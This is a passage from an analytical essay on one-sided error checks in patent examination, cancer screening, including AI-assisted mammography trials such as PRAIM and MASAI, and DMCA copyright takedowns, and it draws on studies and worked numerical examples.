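To see whether examiners respond in this way, Frakes and Wasserman linked the board's rulings to more than 3.9 million applications filed from March 2001 and resolved by May 2017. Of the 15,000 or so examiners in the data, 64% had at least one refusal reversed. They tracked each examiner's grant rate before and after the first reversal, adjusting for the date and for the examiner's experience and pay grade. The rate rose by nearly two percentage points after that reversal. Among the 19% of examiners with at least four reversals, it rose further after each one.

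An increase of two percentage points means only one or two extra grants a year for the average examiner, who makes 73 final decisions annually according to Patent Progress' *Further Evidence That Examiners Can Be Incentivized To Improve Patent Quality* (2018). But if 5,000 examiners responded in the same way, they would grant about 7,300 more patents a year.

Grant rates were already rising before the reversals, so the reversals may not have caused the whole increase. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners start to adjust while an appeal is pending, because they have to defend their decision to the board. When the study instead counted from the day an applicant first appealed one of the examiner's refusals, the grant rate showed no upward trend before that day and began to rise then.

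This makes it more likely that appeals influence examiners. But first appeals include those that the examiner goes on to win, so if having to defend a refusal is enough to make examiners more generous, applicants can push them towards granting even with bad appeals. Part of the jump after a reversal may also come from the disputed application itself, which usually becomes a patent soon afterwards. If the data include that application and the examiner finishes 40 in the next 200 days, one certain grant adds about 0.8 points to the jump.

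Appeals affect the stricter examiners most. Those in the lowest quarter by grant rate were 29 percentage points more likely than those in the highest quarter to have at least one refusal reversed. This is partly because they refuse more applications, but the board was also more likely to reverse each of their refusals. Frakes and Wasserman welcome this effect because it makes examiners more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the average examiner is about right. If the office as a whole grants too many patents, pulling strict examiners towards the average leads to more patents being granted in error.

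### The move to two-sided review in 2012

The America Invents Act of 2011 created three procedures, available from late 2012, that let third parties ask the board to cancel a patent. The most popular is inter partes review, in which the challenger argues that prior art makes the patent invalid. Both refusals and grants can now be reviewed, but the two reviews work very differently in practice.

| | Appeal against a refusal | Challenge to a grant |
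|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The applicant | A third party |
| Median cost in 2017 | Under $10,000 | $350,000 for each side, including any appeal |
| Cases decided in fiscal year 2017 | Over 14,000 | About 1,500 |
| Examiner's role | Defends the refusal in writing | None |
| Examiner's grant rate afterwards | Up nearly 2 points after a first reversal | Down about 0.5 points two years after a first challenge |

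The office made more than 600,000 decisions in 2017. If two-thirds of them were grants, the board decided about one appeal for every 14 refusals and one challenge for every 270 grants. Money explains much of the gap. An applicant who wins an appeal gets a patent. A company that spends $350,000 to cancel a patent also frees its competitors from it, even though they paid nothing, so each company would rather let another bring the challenge.

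Examiners also respond less to challenges than to appeals. The fall of 0.5 points after two years could be due to chance, but after just over three years it had reached about 1.5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Frakes and Wasserman knew when third parties filed challenges but not who won, so they could not measure the effect of losing. The comparison with appeals still seems fair, because examiners became more generous soon after a first appeal, before they knew the result.

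The most likely reason is that examiners get little feedback on the patents they grant. When an applicant appeals, the examiner discusses the refusal with senior colleagues and writes a brief defending it. But the examiner has no part in a later challenge to a grant, and the board doesn't send its decision to the examiner directly. Frakes and Wasserman recommend telling examiners what happened to their patents, which would be an inexpensive improvement. They also suggest that the office's internal reviewers sample more decisions by the quarter of examiners who grant the most.

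Successful challenges cannot show how many patents are invalid, because challengers choose patents that they expect to defeat, just as patients with good cases are more likely to appeal against an insurer. *Rigorous Policy Pilots the USPTO Could Try* (Chien, 2019) reports that by early 2019 the board, which a former chief judge of the main patent appeals court called a "death squad", had found against at least part of 81% of the claims on which it reached a final decision in inter partes reviews. That figure is weak evidence about the patents that nobody challenged.

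### The second pair of eyes

Appeals encouraged examiners to grant patents, but an internal programme had the opposite effect. From about 2000 to 2011, at least two examiners had to approve any patent on a business method, such as a way of processing payments. This "second pair of eyes" review applied only to grants, not refusals, and in May 2005 the office extended it to every technology.

The office says in Inventors Digest that 5.3% of its allowances (decisions to grant) contained errors in fiscal year 2004. The rate fell to 4.6% in 2005 and kept falling for three more years. The office credits the programme, but the wider review began less than five months before the end of fiscal year 2005, so it can explain only part of that year's improvement.

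The allowance error rate also differs from the miss rate, because it measures the share of grants that are wrong rather than the share of bad applications that get through. Suppose examiners initially approve 6,650 applications, 350 of them wrongly, for an error rate of 5.3%. A second review could lower the rate to 4.6% by stopping 46 wrong approvals and no valid ones. It could also reach 4.6% by stopping 70 wrong approvals and 490 valid ones, making seven restrictive errors for each permissive error prevented. The office's account gives no figure for valid applications refused, so readers cannot tell which of these has happened.

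Allowance rates for business methods suggest that such refusals may have been common. IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* examined about 14,000 files and found allowance rates ranging from about 4% to 42% across the ten units that handled these applications. In the two strictest units, 67% and 71% of the appeals that reached the board led to a patent. In the strictest, 78% of successful applicants had to file a notice of appeal first. Small inventors may not have been able to afford that, or to wait the seven years that a patent from this unit took on average.

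But the second pair of eyes was only one cause. The 2008 court ruling in *Bilski* made many business methods harder to patent. The units also handled different subjects, and the applicants who appealed were probably those with strong cases. The figures justify an audit of refusals in those units, but they do not show how many refusals were wrong. Eight years after the programme ended, Chien was still proposing a study of whether it had improved the patents that passed.

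A second examiner may also add little, because someone who uses the same databases under the same time pressure will tend to miss the same evidence. Chien studied 906 patents that the board later invalidated. The examiners' search reports had cited sources other than patents, such as scientific articles, in 13% of cases, compared with 41% for the board's decisions, though this doesn't prove that missing articles caused the errors. Even examiners in another office often agree with the first. Of 202 wholly invalidated US patents with a European counterpart, the European Patent Office had granted the counterpart in 121 cases.

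A different check directly affects examiners' careers. Junior examiners must pass a review to gain the authority to sign most decisions alone. The review lasts nearly two years and covers a large share of their work, including rejections. Blatt and Huang, two former examiners, found that allowances fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% of these examiners' decisions during the review and recovered afterwards. Patent Progress, a site run by a technology-industry association, interprets the fall as better examination. It might be, but examiners would also have allowed fewer applications if they expected reviewers to criticise a bad grant more severely than a bad refusal.

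The ordinary annual review puts little pressure on examiners. A supervisor checks at least four of an examiner's decisions, but calculates the error rate by dividing the errors found by all the decisions the examiner made that year. If an examiner made 73 decisions and the supervisor checked four and found all four wrong, the error rate would be 5.5%, which counts as "commendable", whereas dividing by the number of decisions checked would give 100%.

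### Filing again after a refusal

The office cannot refuse an application for good. An applicant who receives a "final" rejection can file repeat applications for as long as they are willing to pay, and only one has to succeed. If another attempt costs $10,000 and the patent would be worth $200,000, trying again is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%, even if the claim is invalid.

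Applicants can also look for a more generous examiner. IPWatchdog advised those whose applications were stuck in a strict unit to file a new one describing the invention slightly differently, in the hope that it would go to another unit. It gave the example of a patented method for analysing commuting routes, which resembled a business method but had gone to a unit with an allowance rate of 84%.

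Repeat filing can wear down the whole office as well as an individual examiner. Each refusal may put another application in the queue, while a grant usually ends the matter and brings in fees. Frakes and Wasserman argued in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015) that this gives an overloaded office a reason to grant patents it should refuse. More than 600,000 applications were then waiting, and nearly 40% were repeat filings.

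If the theory is right, a shortage of resources should raise the office's grant rate most in technologies where applicants often file again, because a grant saves the most work there. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman used data on 4.7 million applications over about twenty years to compare these technologies with ones where repeat filing was rare, before and after the office's resources deteriorated.

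Suppose the grant rate rises from 60% to 68% in the first group and from 60% to 63% in the second. A general improvement in applications could explain the three-point rise that both groups share. The method attributes the other five points to the incentive created by repeat filing. This is a quasi-experiment because nobody assigned technologies to the groups at random, so it could mislead if something else, such as a change in software law, affected only one group at the same time.

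As predicted, the office granted disproportionately more patents in fields with many repeat filings, including software, business methods, medical instruments and genetics. The study shows that the office's workload affected its decisions, which should depend only on the invention. It is less direct evidence that the extra patents were invalid, since an overloaded office might also stop making petty objections to good applications. Reviewing a sample of the extra grants would help settle this.

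The patent office may have been under pressure both to refuse and to grant business-method applications, since an extra examiner looked for reasons to refuse them and a backlog gave the office a reason to grant them. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out for each application. A persistent company could benefit from the backlog while an inventor with a valid claim gave up after the first refusal.

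Banning repeat applications would hurt applicants the office has wrongly refused, because filing again is one of their remedies. A fee that rises with each attempt would be better. Applicants with good claims should need fewer attempts on average, so the fee would fall mainly on those with weak claims. A discount could protect small inventors.

### Grants and internal checks in 2026

The office's backlog is still long, but it fell from 837,928 unexamined applications in January 2025 to 776,995 in April 2026, according to the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026). The drop is progress, but a backlog can shrink because examiners work faster, grant more easily or grow in number. Whether the office had sacrificed quality for speed came up at a Senate hearing described in Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume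 Institution Calls*.

About 75% of the patent applications resolved in March 2026 became patents, and the rest were abandoned, according to Crouch's *The Real-Time View*. This figure, the allowance rate, understates how often applicants who keep trying get a patent. Crouch's *The Third Way* explains, about a related measure, that the data count each application in a family separately. If an inventor abandons one application and gets a patent from the next, the statistics show a 50% success rate, even though the invention was patented.

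The office also announced an internal study of large patent families in 2025, after senators complained that drug companies were surrounding single products with many overlapping patents. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Study into Applications with Large Patent Families Raises Questions* reports that reviewers looked at allowed applications from such families and found that the examiner might have missed a double-patenting problem in nearly 22%. Double patenting occurs when an owner claims the same invention, or an obvious variation on it, more than once. In about 60% of the flagged cases, the applicant then filed a terminal disclaimer, which typically prevents the later patent from outlasting the earlier one. About 30% led to amended claims.

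These responses suggest that many of the flagged mistakes were real. But the study covered only allowances, so it could not show how often examiners wrongly raised double-patenting objections. Cassandra Spyrou, who runs the office's quality reviews, said that preventing improper rejections was just as important. IPWatchdog also reports that examiners changed their decisions without telling applicants that a second reviewer had prompted the change, so applicants could not answer the reviewer's reasoning.

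The office already has much of what it needs to measure errors in both refusals and grants. Its reviewers check a random sample of about 12,000 office actions every year, including both rejections and allowances, and the study drew on this sample. If half were rejections, the office could estimate the error rate among them to within about 1.3 percentage points. These estimates would be more useful if outside experts rechecked some of the reviews, since the office would otherwise be checking its own work.

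USPTO announced a newer initiative that, starting in fiscal year 2026, directs extra reviews to the parts of the office whose statistics deviate most from the norm. This could catch units that are too strict or too lenient, but it would not catch an error that every unit makes, because no unit would stand out.

### Fewer challenges to granted patents

Since 2025 the office has made grants much harder to challenge. The office must agree to hear a challenge before it goes to trial. It accepted 68% of petitions in fiscal year 2024, 50% in 2025 and 38% (314 of 823) in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026).

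Most of the fall came from denials unrelated to the patent's validity. RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* traces them to March 2025, when the acting director took over decisions on whether to deny challenges on discretionary grounds. One new ground was "settled expectations", which protects patents that have been in force for a long time. Owners do invest in reliance on their patents. But the absence of earlier challenges is weak evidence that a patent is valid, because a company has little reason to spend $350,000 on a challenge until the patent threatens its business.

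In October 2025 the new director, John Squires, took personal control of the whole decision on whether to accept a challenge. By 1 December, he had denied 99 of 105 petitions on discretionary grounds, denied two on the merits, and accepted four (Crouch 2025, *So You're Telling Me There's a Chance*).

The rate later recovered somewhat, but discretionary denials still blocked many plausible challenges. In the nine months to June 2026, the office denied 407 petitions on discretionary grounds. It accepted 75% of the 416 petitions it decided on other grounds, mainly the merits. If the 407 were equally strong, about 300 challenges that deserved a trial were denied one. They may have been weaker on average, so this is a rough estimate.

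In November 2026 Squires returned part of the decision to panels of judges. Quinn (2026) reports in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges* that the panels have assessed the merits again since 16 November. The director still screens every petition first. Squires and Duffy (2026) report in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* that discretionary denials fell from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026, and say that challengers have adapted to the new rules.

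Many third parties have adapted by not filing. They filed 1,433 petitions in fiscal year 2025, or 119 a month, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2025). In the next nine months they filed 395, or 44 a month. About 48 petitions a month would get past the director with 119 filed and a 60% denial rate, but only about 37 would with 44 filed and a 15% denial rate. The lower denial rate doesn't mean the board is reviewing more patents.

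A rule the office proposed in October 2025 would restrict challenges further. According to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*, it would limit inter partes review to claims that nobody had challenged in litigation or whose litigation had ended early. The rule was still not final a year later, when an industry group urged the government to adopt it (McDermott, 2026, *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). The rule would spare patent owners from defending the same claim repeatedly, but one company's failed lawsuit could prevent another company with better evidence from going to the board.

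The average wait for a refused applicant's appeal fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Applicants who lose can still file again as often as they like, but someone who challenges a granted patent may not get a hearing at all.

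## Cancer screening: second readings of normal results

A cancer that a screening test misses can go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms, much as an invalid patent can go unnoticed until a competitor challenges it. Screening has no competitors looking for these mistakes, so the programmes have to look for them. Many do this by rereading results already called normal.

In a cervical smear test, a nurse or doctor collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory screener looks at them under a microscope for changes that could develop into cancer. If the screener calls the smear abnormal, a senior colleague checks it. The woman may then have a colposcopy, in which a doctor examines her cervix and can take a biopsy (a small piece of tissue for testing). If the screener was wrong, one of these steps usually reveals the mistake. If the screener calls the smear normal, nothing more happens until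 her next test, often three or five years later.

This is one-sided feedback, as in apple tasting, except that here the approvals go unchecked. But the slide still exists, so the laboratory can look at it again without putting anyone at risk.

### Rereading 10% of normal smears or all of them

The US Code of Federal Regulations requires a supervisor to confirm every abnormal cervical smear. Laboratories must also reread at least 10% of the smears that screeners call normal before reporting the results. They must choose these smears at random but include some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. If 3% of a laboratory's 100,000 smears are abnormal, supervisors check all 3,000 and the laboratory rereads at least 9,700 of the 97,000 normal ones.

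A random audit works best if nobody can guess which cases it will cover. Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart (2008), in *Informatics applied to cytology*, explain that laboratory software typically holds back every tenth normal result across the whole laboratory for rereading. Because many screeners work at once, none can predict whose result will be the tenth. The software should then stop the original screener from changing the result. A supervisor can also set a higher percentage for a new employee or one whose work has caused concern. The rereadings help determine how many slides each screener may examine per day, up to a legal maximum of 100.

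When a woman has a seriously abnormal result, the laboratory must also reread any normal smears it still has from her previous five years. This finds mistakes efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because it starts with women who turned out to be ill. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review by the US public-health agency, includes one state laboratory that did both kinds of check. It found abnormalities in 0.7% of a random sample of normal smears and 13.6% of the earlier smears of women with a serious abnormality. Pantanowitz and colleagues write that the five-year review has raised concerns about liability because it can give a patient evidence for a lawsuit.

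*Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes a British policy of spending 60 seconds rereading every smear that the first screener had called normal or inadequate. By 1999, all laboratories in Wales and 96% of those in England were doing some form of quick rereading.

Schenck (2000), in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing. A metaanalysis*, pooled 14 studies of quick rereading and compared them with seven that had data on full rereading. For a laboratory with 100,000 normal smears, the results work out as follows:

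| | Quick reread of all | Full reread of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal smears found | 180 | 38 |
| Seriously abnormal smears found | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| Reading time | about 1,800 hours | about 800 hours |

The reading times are rough estimates that assume one minute for a quick look and about five minutes for a full one, the fastest pace US rules allow. They also include a full look at the roughly 2,000 smears that quick rereading flags, of which only about 9% are abnormal. Even so, quick rereading finds about twice as many abnormal smears per hour as full rereading does. A full reading is more thorough, but a laboratory that rereads a random 10% can correct only about 10% of its mistakes, even if the second reader is perfect.

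### When the second reader also misses things

The 10% rule is not a useful way to measure the miss rate of the first screening, because second readers miss too many abnormal slides themselves. *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001) analysed 25,124 slides from a trial of an automated screening device. Ordinary rereading missed 73% of the abnormal slides, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. This is probably because the first screener has already removed the easy cases and the second reader expects almost every slide to be normal.

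Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 abnormal smears and its screeners miss 200 of them. If it rereads every smear they called normal and catches 27% of the missed ones, it finds 54. It will conclude that it missed 54 out of 854, or 6%, when it actually missed 20%. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) describes a similar gap in practice. Most US laboratories that measure themselves by rereading report a sensitivity (the share of abnormal cases they catch) "well above 95%", while large blinded studies put it at around 80%.

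Doing the quick look first solves much of this problem. One screener glances at each slide, and a second then examines it fully without knowing what the first thought. Suppose the full examination finds 800 abnormal smears, of which the quick look had flagged 520, or 65%. Suppose the quick look also flagged 130 abnormal smears that the full examination missed. If those 130 were 65% of all the abnormal smears the full examination missed, it missed 200 in total. The true number is higher if the missed smears were harder to spot at a glance. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used a correction of this kind on 51,792 smears at a Montreal laboratory. The laboratory's overall sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, but individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

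Another solution is to plant cases with a known answer. Castanon reports that at least two Welsh laboratories mixed slides known to be abnormal with those awaiting a quick reread. An insurer could do the same to test whether its clinicians read the denials they sign.

Laboratories now read far fewer smears, because many programmes first test for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. Under England's 2025 guidance, *Cervical screening*, screeners examine the cells only if this test is positive. Screeners can report normal cells themselves, but a consultant must report abnormal ones. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that some US laboratories reread every normal smear from women with a positive HPV test. This is a better use of a second reader than rereading a purely random sample, because these women have a higher risk of disease. However, a laboratory still needs the random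 sample to measure its overall miss rate.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In many breast-screening programmes, two specialists independently read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Germany, if either reader finds something suspicious, they discuss the scan with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The clinic recalls the woman for more tests only if the suspicion remains. If both readers call the scan normal, there is no conference.

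Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader to settle disagreements between the two readers and 33 used a group. Some also reviewed scans for which both readers had recommended a recall, to reduce the number of recalls. This review is one-sided because it can prevent a needless recall but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reader adds in 99,013 screenings. The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 82, from 616 to 698, and the number of healthy women recalled by 530, from 2,312 to 2,842. Leaving aside the work of about 1,200 extra readings for each additional cancer, the second reading is worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false recall.

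### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

Software can now do some of this second reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A woman was in the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists reading her mammogram used an AI system from the company Vara. This group had 260,739 women, and the rest formed the control group.

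The system tags the least suspicious scans, about 57% of the total, as "normal" before anyone reads them. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first reads such a scan without help. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious, the system displays an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist for a second decision. The radiologist can accept or reject the alert. The system shows no such alert when a radiologist is suspicious of a scan it has tagged as normal, so the safety net is one-sided and checks only for scans wrongly called normal.

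| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans that the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown because a radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Alerts that the radiologist accepted | 1,077 |
| Recalls that followed | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

The alerts led to 337 false recalls, or 1.7 for each cancer found, compared with 6.5 for the human second reader described above. The comparison is rough because the programmes differ and in Germany a conference has to agree to each recall. Eisemann and colleagues say the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

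The software could save much more work if programmes let it sign off scans it tags "normal" without a radiologist. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women despite the tag, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving these scans unread would have avoided 94 false recalls for each cancer missed. In a simulation by Eisemann and colleagues, this policy reduced reading by 57% and recalls by 15% compared with the control group, while still finding 16.7% more cancers.

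But radiologists may have overlooked other cancers among the tagged scans. In the control group, where they read the scans without AI support, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 1.3 per 10,000 such scans. The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less attentive, although radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these scans to a conference. The cancer counts are also small, the groups were not randomly assigned, and some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in their list of scans.

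Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures depend heavily on how they were adjusted. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they could see the "normal" tags in their list of scans before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, which left a disproportionate number of cancers in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to give most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal.

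Without the adjustment, the detection rates per 1,000 were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the statistical model. The model passed several tests, including one that replaced the AI with a placebo and correctly showed almost no effect. But some of the researchers work for Vara, and a randomised trial would make the adjustment unnecessary.

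### MASAI: a randomised trial with two years of follow-up

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

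Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) also counted interval cancers in the final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. Some were too small to see at screening, so not all of them are readers' mistakes.

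| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the clinic does not recall, was 98.5% in both groups, so the false-block rate was 1.5% in both. The miss rate was 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without it.

There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it succeeded. This is strong evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for low-risk scans without missing many more cancers, but not that AI reduces the number missed.

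### Verification bias

PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which was long enough to confirm the cancers that radiologists had found but too short to reveal most of the ones they had missed. Studies that confirm only positive results have verification bias, which makes a test look better at finding disease than it is.

Suppose 10,000 women have a screening test and 100 of them have cancer. The test catches 70 of these cancers and leads to 400 false recalls. Every recalled woman gets further tests that settle whether she has cancer, but only a random 10% of the women with normal results get these tests.

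| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled, all checked | 70 | 400 |
| Normal result, checked | 3 | 950 |
| Normal result, not checked | 27 | 8,550 |

A researcher who uses only the women with known outcomes will calculate a miss rate of 3/73, or 4%, when the true rate is 30%. The false-block rate will appear to be 400/1,350, or 30%, when it is really 4%. If nobody with a normal result had further tests, the miss rate would appear to be zero.

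Because the 10% sample is random, the researcher can correct both figures by multiplying the sample's counts by ten. But the correction is imprecise when missed cancers are rare. The sample could easily have contained one cancer or six instead of three, and the estimated miss rate would be 13% or 46%. A programme therefore needs a large sample of normal results, or a long follow-up like MASAI's.

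Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an earlier version of Vara's software on data in which the only cancers were those that screening had found. Two radiologists together therefore had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. In one of the tests, a single radiologist scored 87% and the software alone scored 85%. In MASAI's control group, where researchers also counted interval cancers, two radiologists caught only 74%. If two radiologists also caught 74% in Germany, a single radiologist would have caught about 64%, not 87%. The software also got no credit for spotting a cancer that both radiologists had missed.

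PRAIM avoided part of this problem because radiologists could send women for further tests after an alert. But they rejected 1,156 alerts, and the study does not yet show how many of those women had cancer.

Routine quality control can have the same bias. In a College of American Pathologists survey, 243 of 389 laboratories monitored their pathologists by looking for serious disagreements between smears and biopsies (reported in Goyal, 2025). Women with normal smears seldom have biopsies, so this method is much better at finding false alarms than missed disease.

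### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers would never have caused symptoms, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. A woman diagnosed with one may have surgery or radiotherapy she did not need. Neither a biopsy nor a second reading can reveal the overdiagnosis, because she does have cancer. A programme that rereads normal results to look for missed cancers will count her case as a success.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it, so DCIS accounted for more than half of the extra cancers. They also found more invasive cancers with AI, 5.2 per 1,000 compared with 4.8, but that difference could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, they found more of the least aggressive grade and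 fewer of the most aggressive when using AI.

Overdiagnosis can also inflate sensitivity. MASAI's percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%. The other 65 or so additional cancers may be ones that the control group's next screening would have found. If so, the women benefited from earlier diagnosis if it made treatment easier or more effective. Some may also be overdiagnosed. Lund University says most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, which is more reassuring than an increase in DCIS.

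The possibility of overdiagnosis weakens the case for a second reading. Suppose a fifth of the 82 extra cancers that the human second reader found were harmless, and that treating a harmless cancer is half as bad as missing a dangerous one. The second reading is then worthwhile only if missing a dangerous cancer is more than about 9 times as bad as a false recall, rather than 6.5 times. The right policy also depends on the type of cancer, just as the right standard of evidence for a drug depends on the disease. A programme could set its software to show alerts at a lower level of suspicion for signs of invasive cancer than for signs of DCIS.

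To measure overdiagnosis, researchers need to keep counting cancers in both groups of a trial. If AI only finds cancers earlier, the control group should catch up at later screenings. If the AI group still has more cancers in total many years later, the excess is probably overdiagnosis. The alerts that PRAIM's radiologists rejected may provide earlier evidence, because those women were not treated immediately. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine their outcomes after two to three years. If many have developed invasive cancer by then, radiologists should accept more alerts, but if few have, the rejections probably spared at least some women unnecessary treatment.

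## Online takedowns: false complaints where removal is hardly checked

Screening programmes recheck scans that a radiologist has called normal, but when a website refuses a user's post by removing it after a complaint, hardly anyone checks that decision. Under US copyright law, a website takes a risk by leaving material up and almost no risk by removing it, so people can use false complaints to get rid of things they dislike.

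### How copyright takedown works

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects websites from paying damages when their users infringe copyright. A website that hosts users' material keeps this protection only if it promptly removes material after receiving a proper complaint, called a takedown notice (17 U.S.C. § 512). A similar rule requires search engines to remove links.

A website that ignores a notice may win in court if the material is lawful, but if it loses, damages can reach $150,000 for each work. If it removes the material in good faith, the law generally protects it from the user's claims, even if the material turns out to be lawful.

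Suppose leaving up an infringing item costs a website $5,000 on average, and removing a lawful one costs it $1 in goodwill. Under the threshold rule, the website should remove anything with more than a 0.02% chance of being infringing. But if an infringing item costs the copyright owner $500 and a wrongful removal costs the user $500, the right threshold for society is 50%.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of notices. Most services said they removed material when they were unsure, and four removed everything complainants asked them to. One service with a review board for borderline cases described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Services that depended on a loyal community of users were more willing to challenge notices.

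### Why users seldom contest a removal

A user can ask a host to restore material by sending a counter-notice. The host passes the notice to the complainant and must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues the user first. Search engines have no such duty, and they don't have to tell a page's owner that they have removed a link to it.

The law requires more of the user than of the complainant. The user must swear under penalty of perjury to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name and address, and agree that a federal court can hear the case. The complainant must swear under penalty of perjury only to being authorised to act for the copyright owner, and can claim infringement with an unsworn statement of good-faith belief.

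Services told Urban and colleagues that most users know little about copyright and find the notices frightening. A counter-notice also gives the complainant the user's address, which can be dangerous if the complainant is an abusive former partner. Even a successful counter-notice can restore material too late. When YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign adverts in October 2008, a two-week wait for restoration was a large part of the time left before the presidential election.

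Only one of the services and copyright owners in the study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices and received seven counter-notices in two years. Two concerned the owner's mistakes, which would suggest an error rate of about 0.02% if everyone wrongly targeted had objected. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that, according to the owner, knew it would not sue them there. The procedure can therefore help pirates outside the reach of American courts, while honest users are too afraid to use it.

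The law also penalizes false notices by requiring anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation to pay for the harm it causes, including legal fees. Loren (2011) found that few people had brought claims under this rule. These claims are hard to win because the victim has to show that the sender knew the notice was false. A victim who wins can recover only proven losses.

Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted short excerpts from recordings of city government meetings, and takedown notices temporarily shut down its YouTube channel. A federal court ruled that a sender's subjective belief in infringement is enough, even if it is unreasonable and self-serving, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026). The foundation (EFF) represents the journalists and plans to appeal.

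Senders shouldn't have to pay for every honest mistake, because artists without lawyers might then stop sending valid notices. But a sender who wants to silence somebody should at least need a reasonable belief that the material infringes copyright. False notices can also lead to someone losing their account, since the DMCA requires services to have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

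### How many takedown requests are questionable?

Urban and colleagues also examined requests in Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million made between May and October 2013. The researchers and a team of law students compared each request with the page it targeted.

In 4.2% of cases, the page did not match the copyrighted work. One request on behalf of the singer Usher, for example, targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. In total, 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity. The most common problem was that a request may not have met the law's basic requirements (15.4%), usually because it did not clearly identify the work or the material to remove. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair use, copying that the law permits without the owner's consent,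 such as some parodies. The peer-reviewed version, *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), gives the overall figure as 31%.

A questionable request may still have been valid, since the reviewers did not try to determine whether each page broke the law. In 26% of cases they could not examine the material, often because it was no longer online, and assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. This probably made the count of questionable requests too low. But even a mismatched request may remove something unlawful. The copy of *The House of Usher*, for example, may itself have been pirated. About 70% of the requests concerned file-sharing or file-search sites, where a vague request is less likely to remove lawful material.

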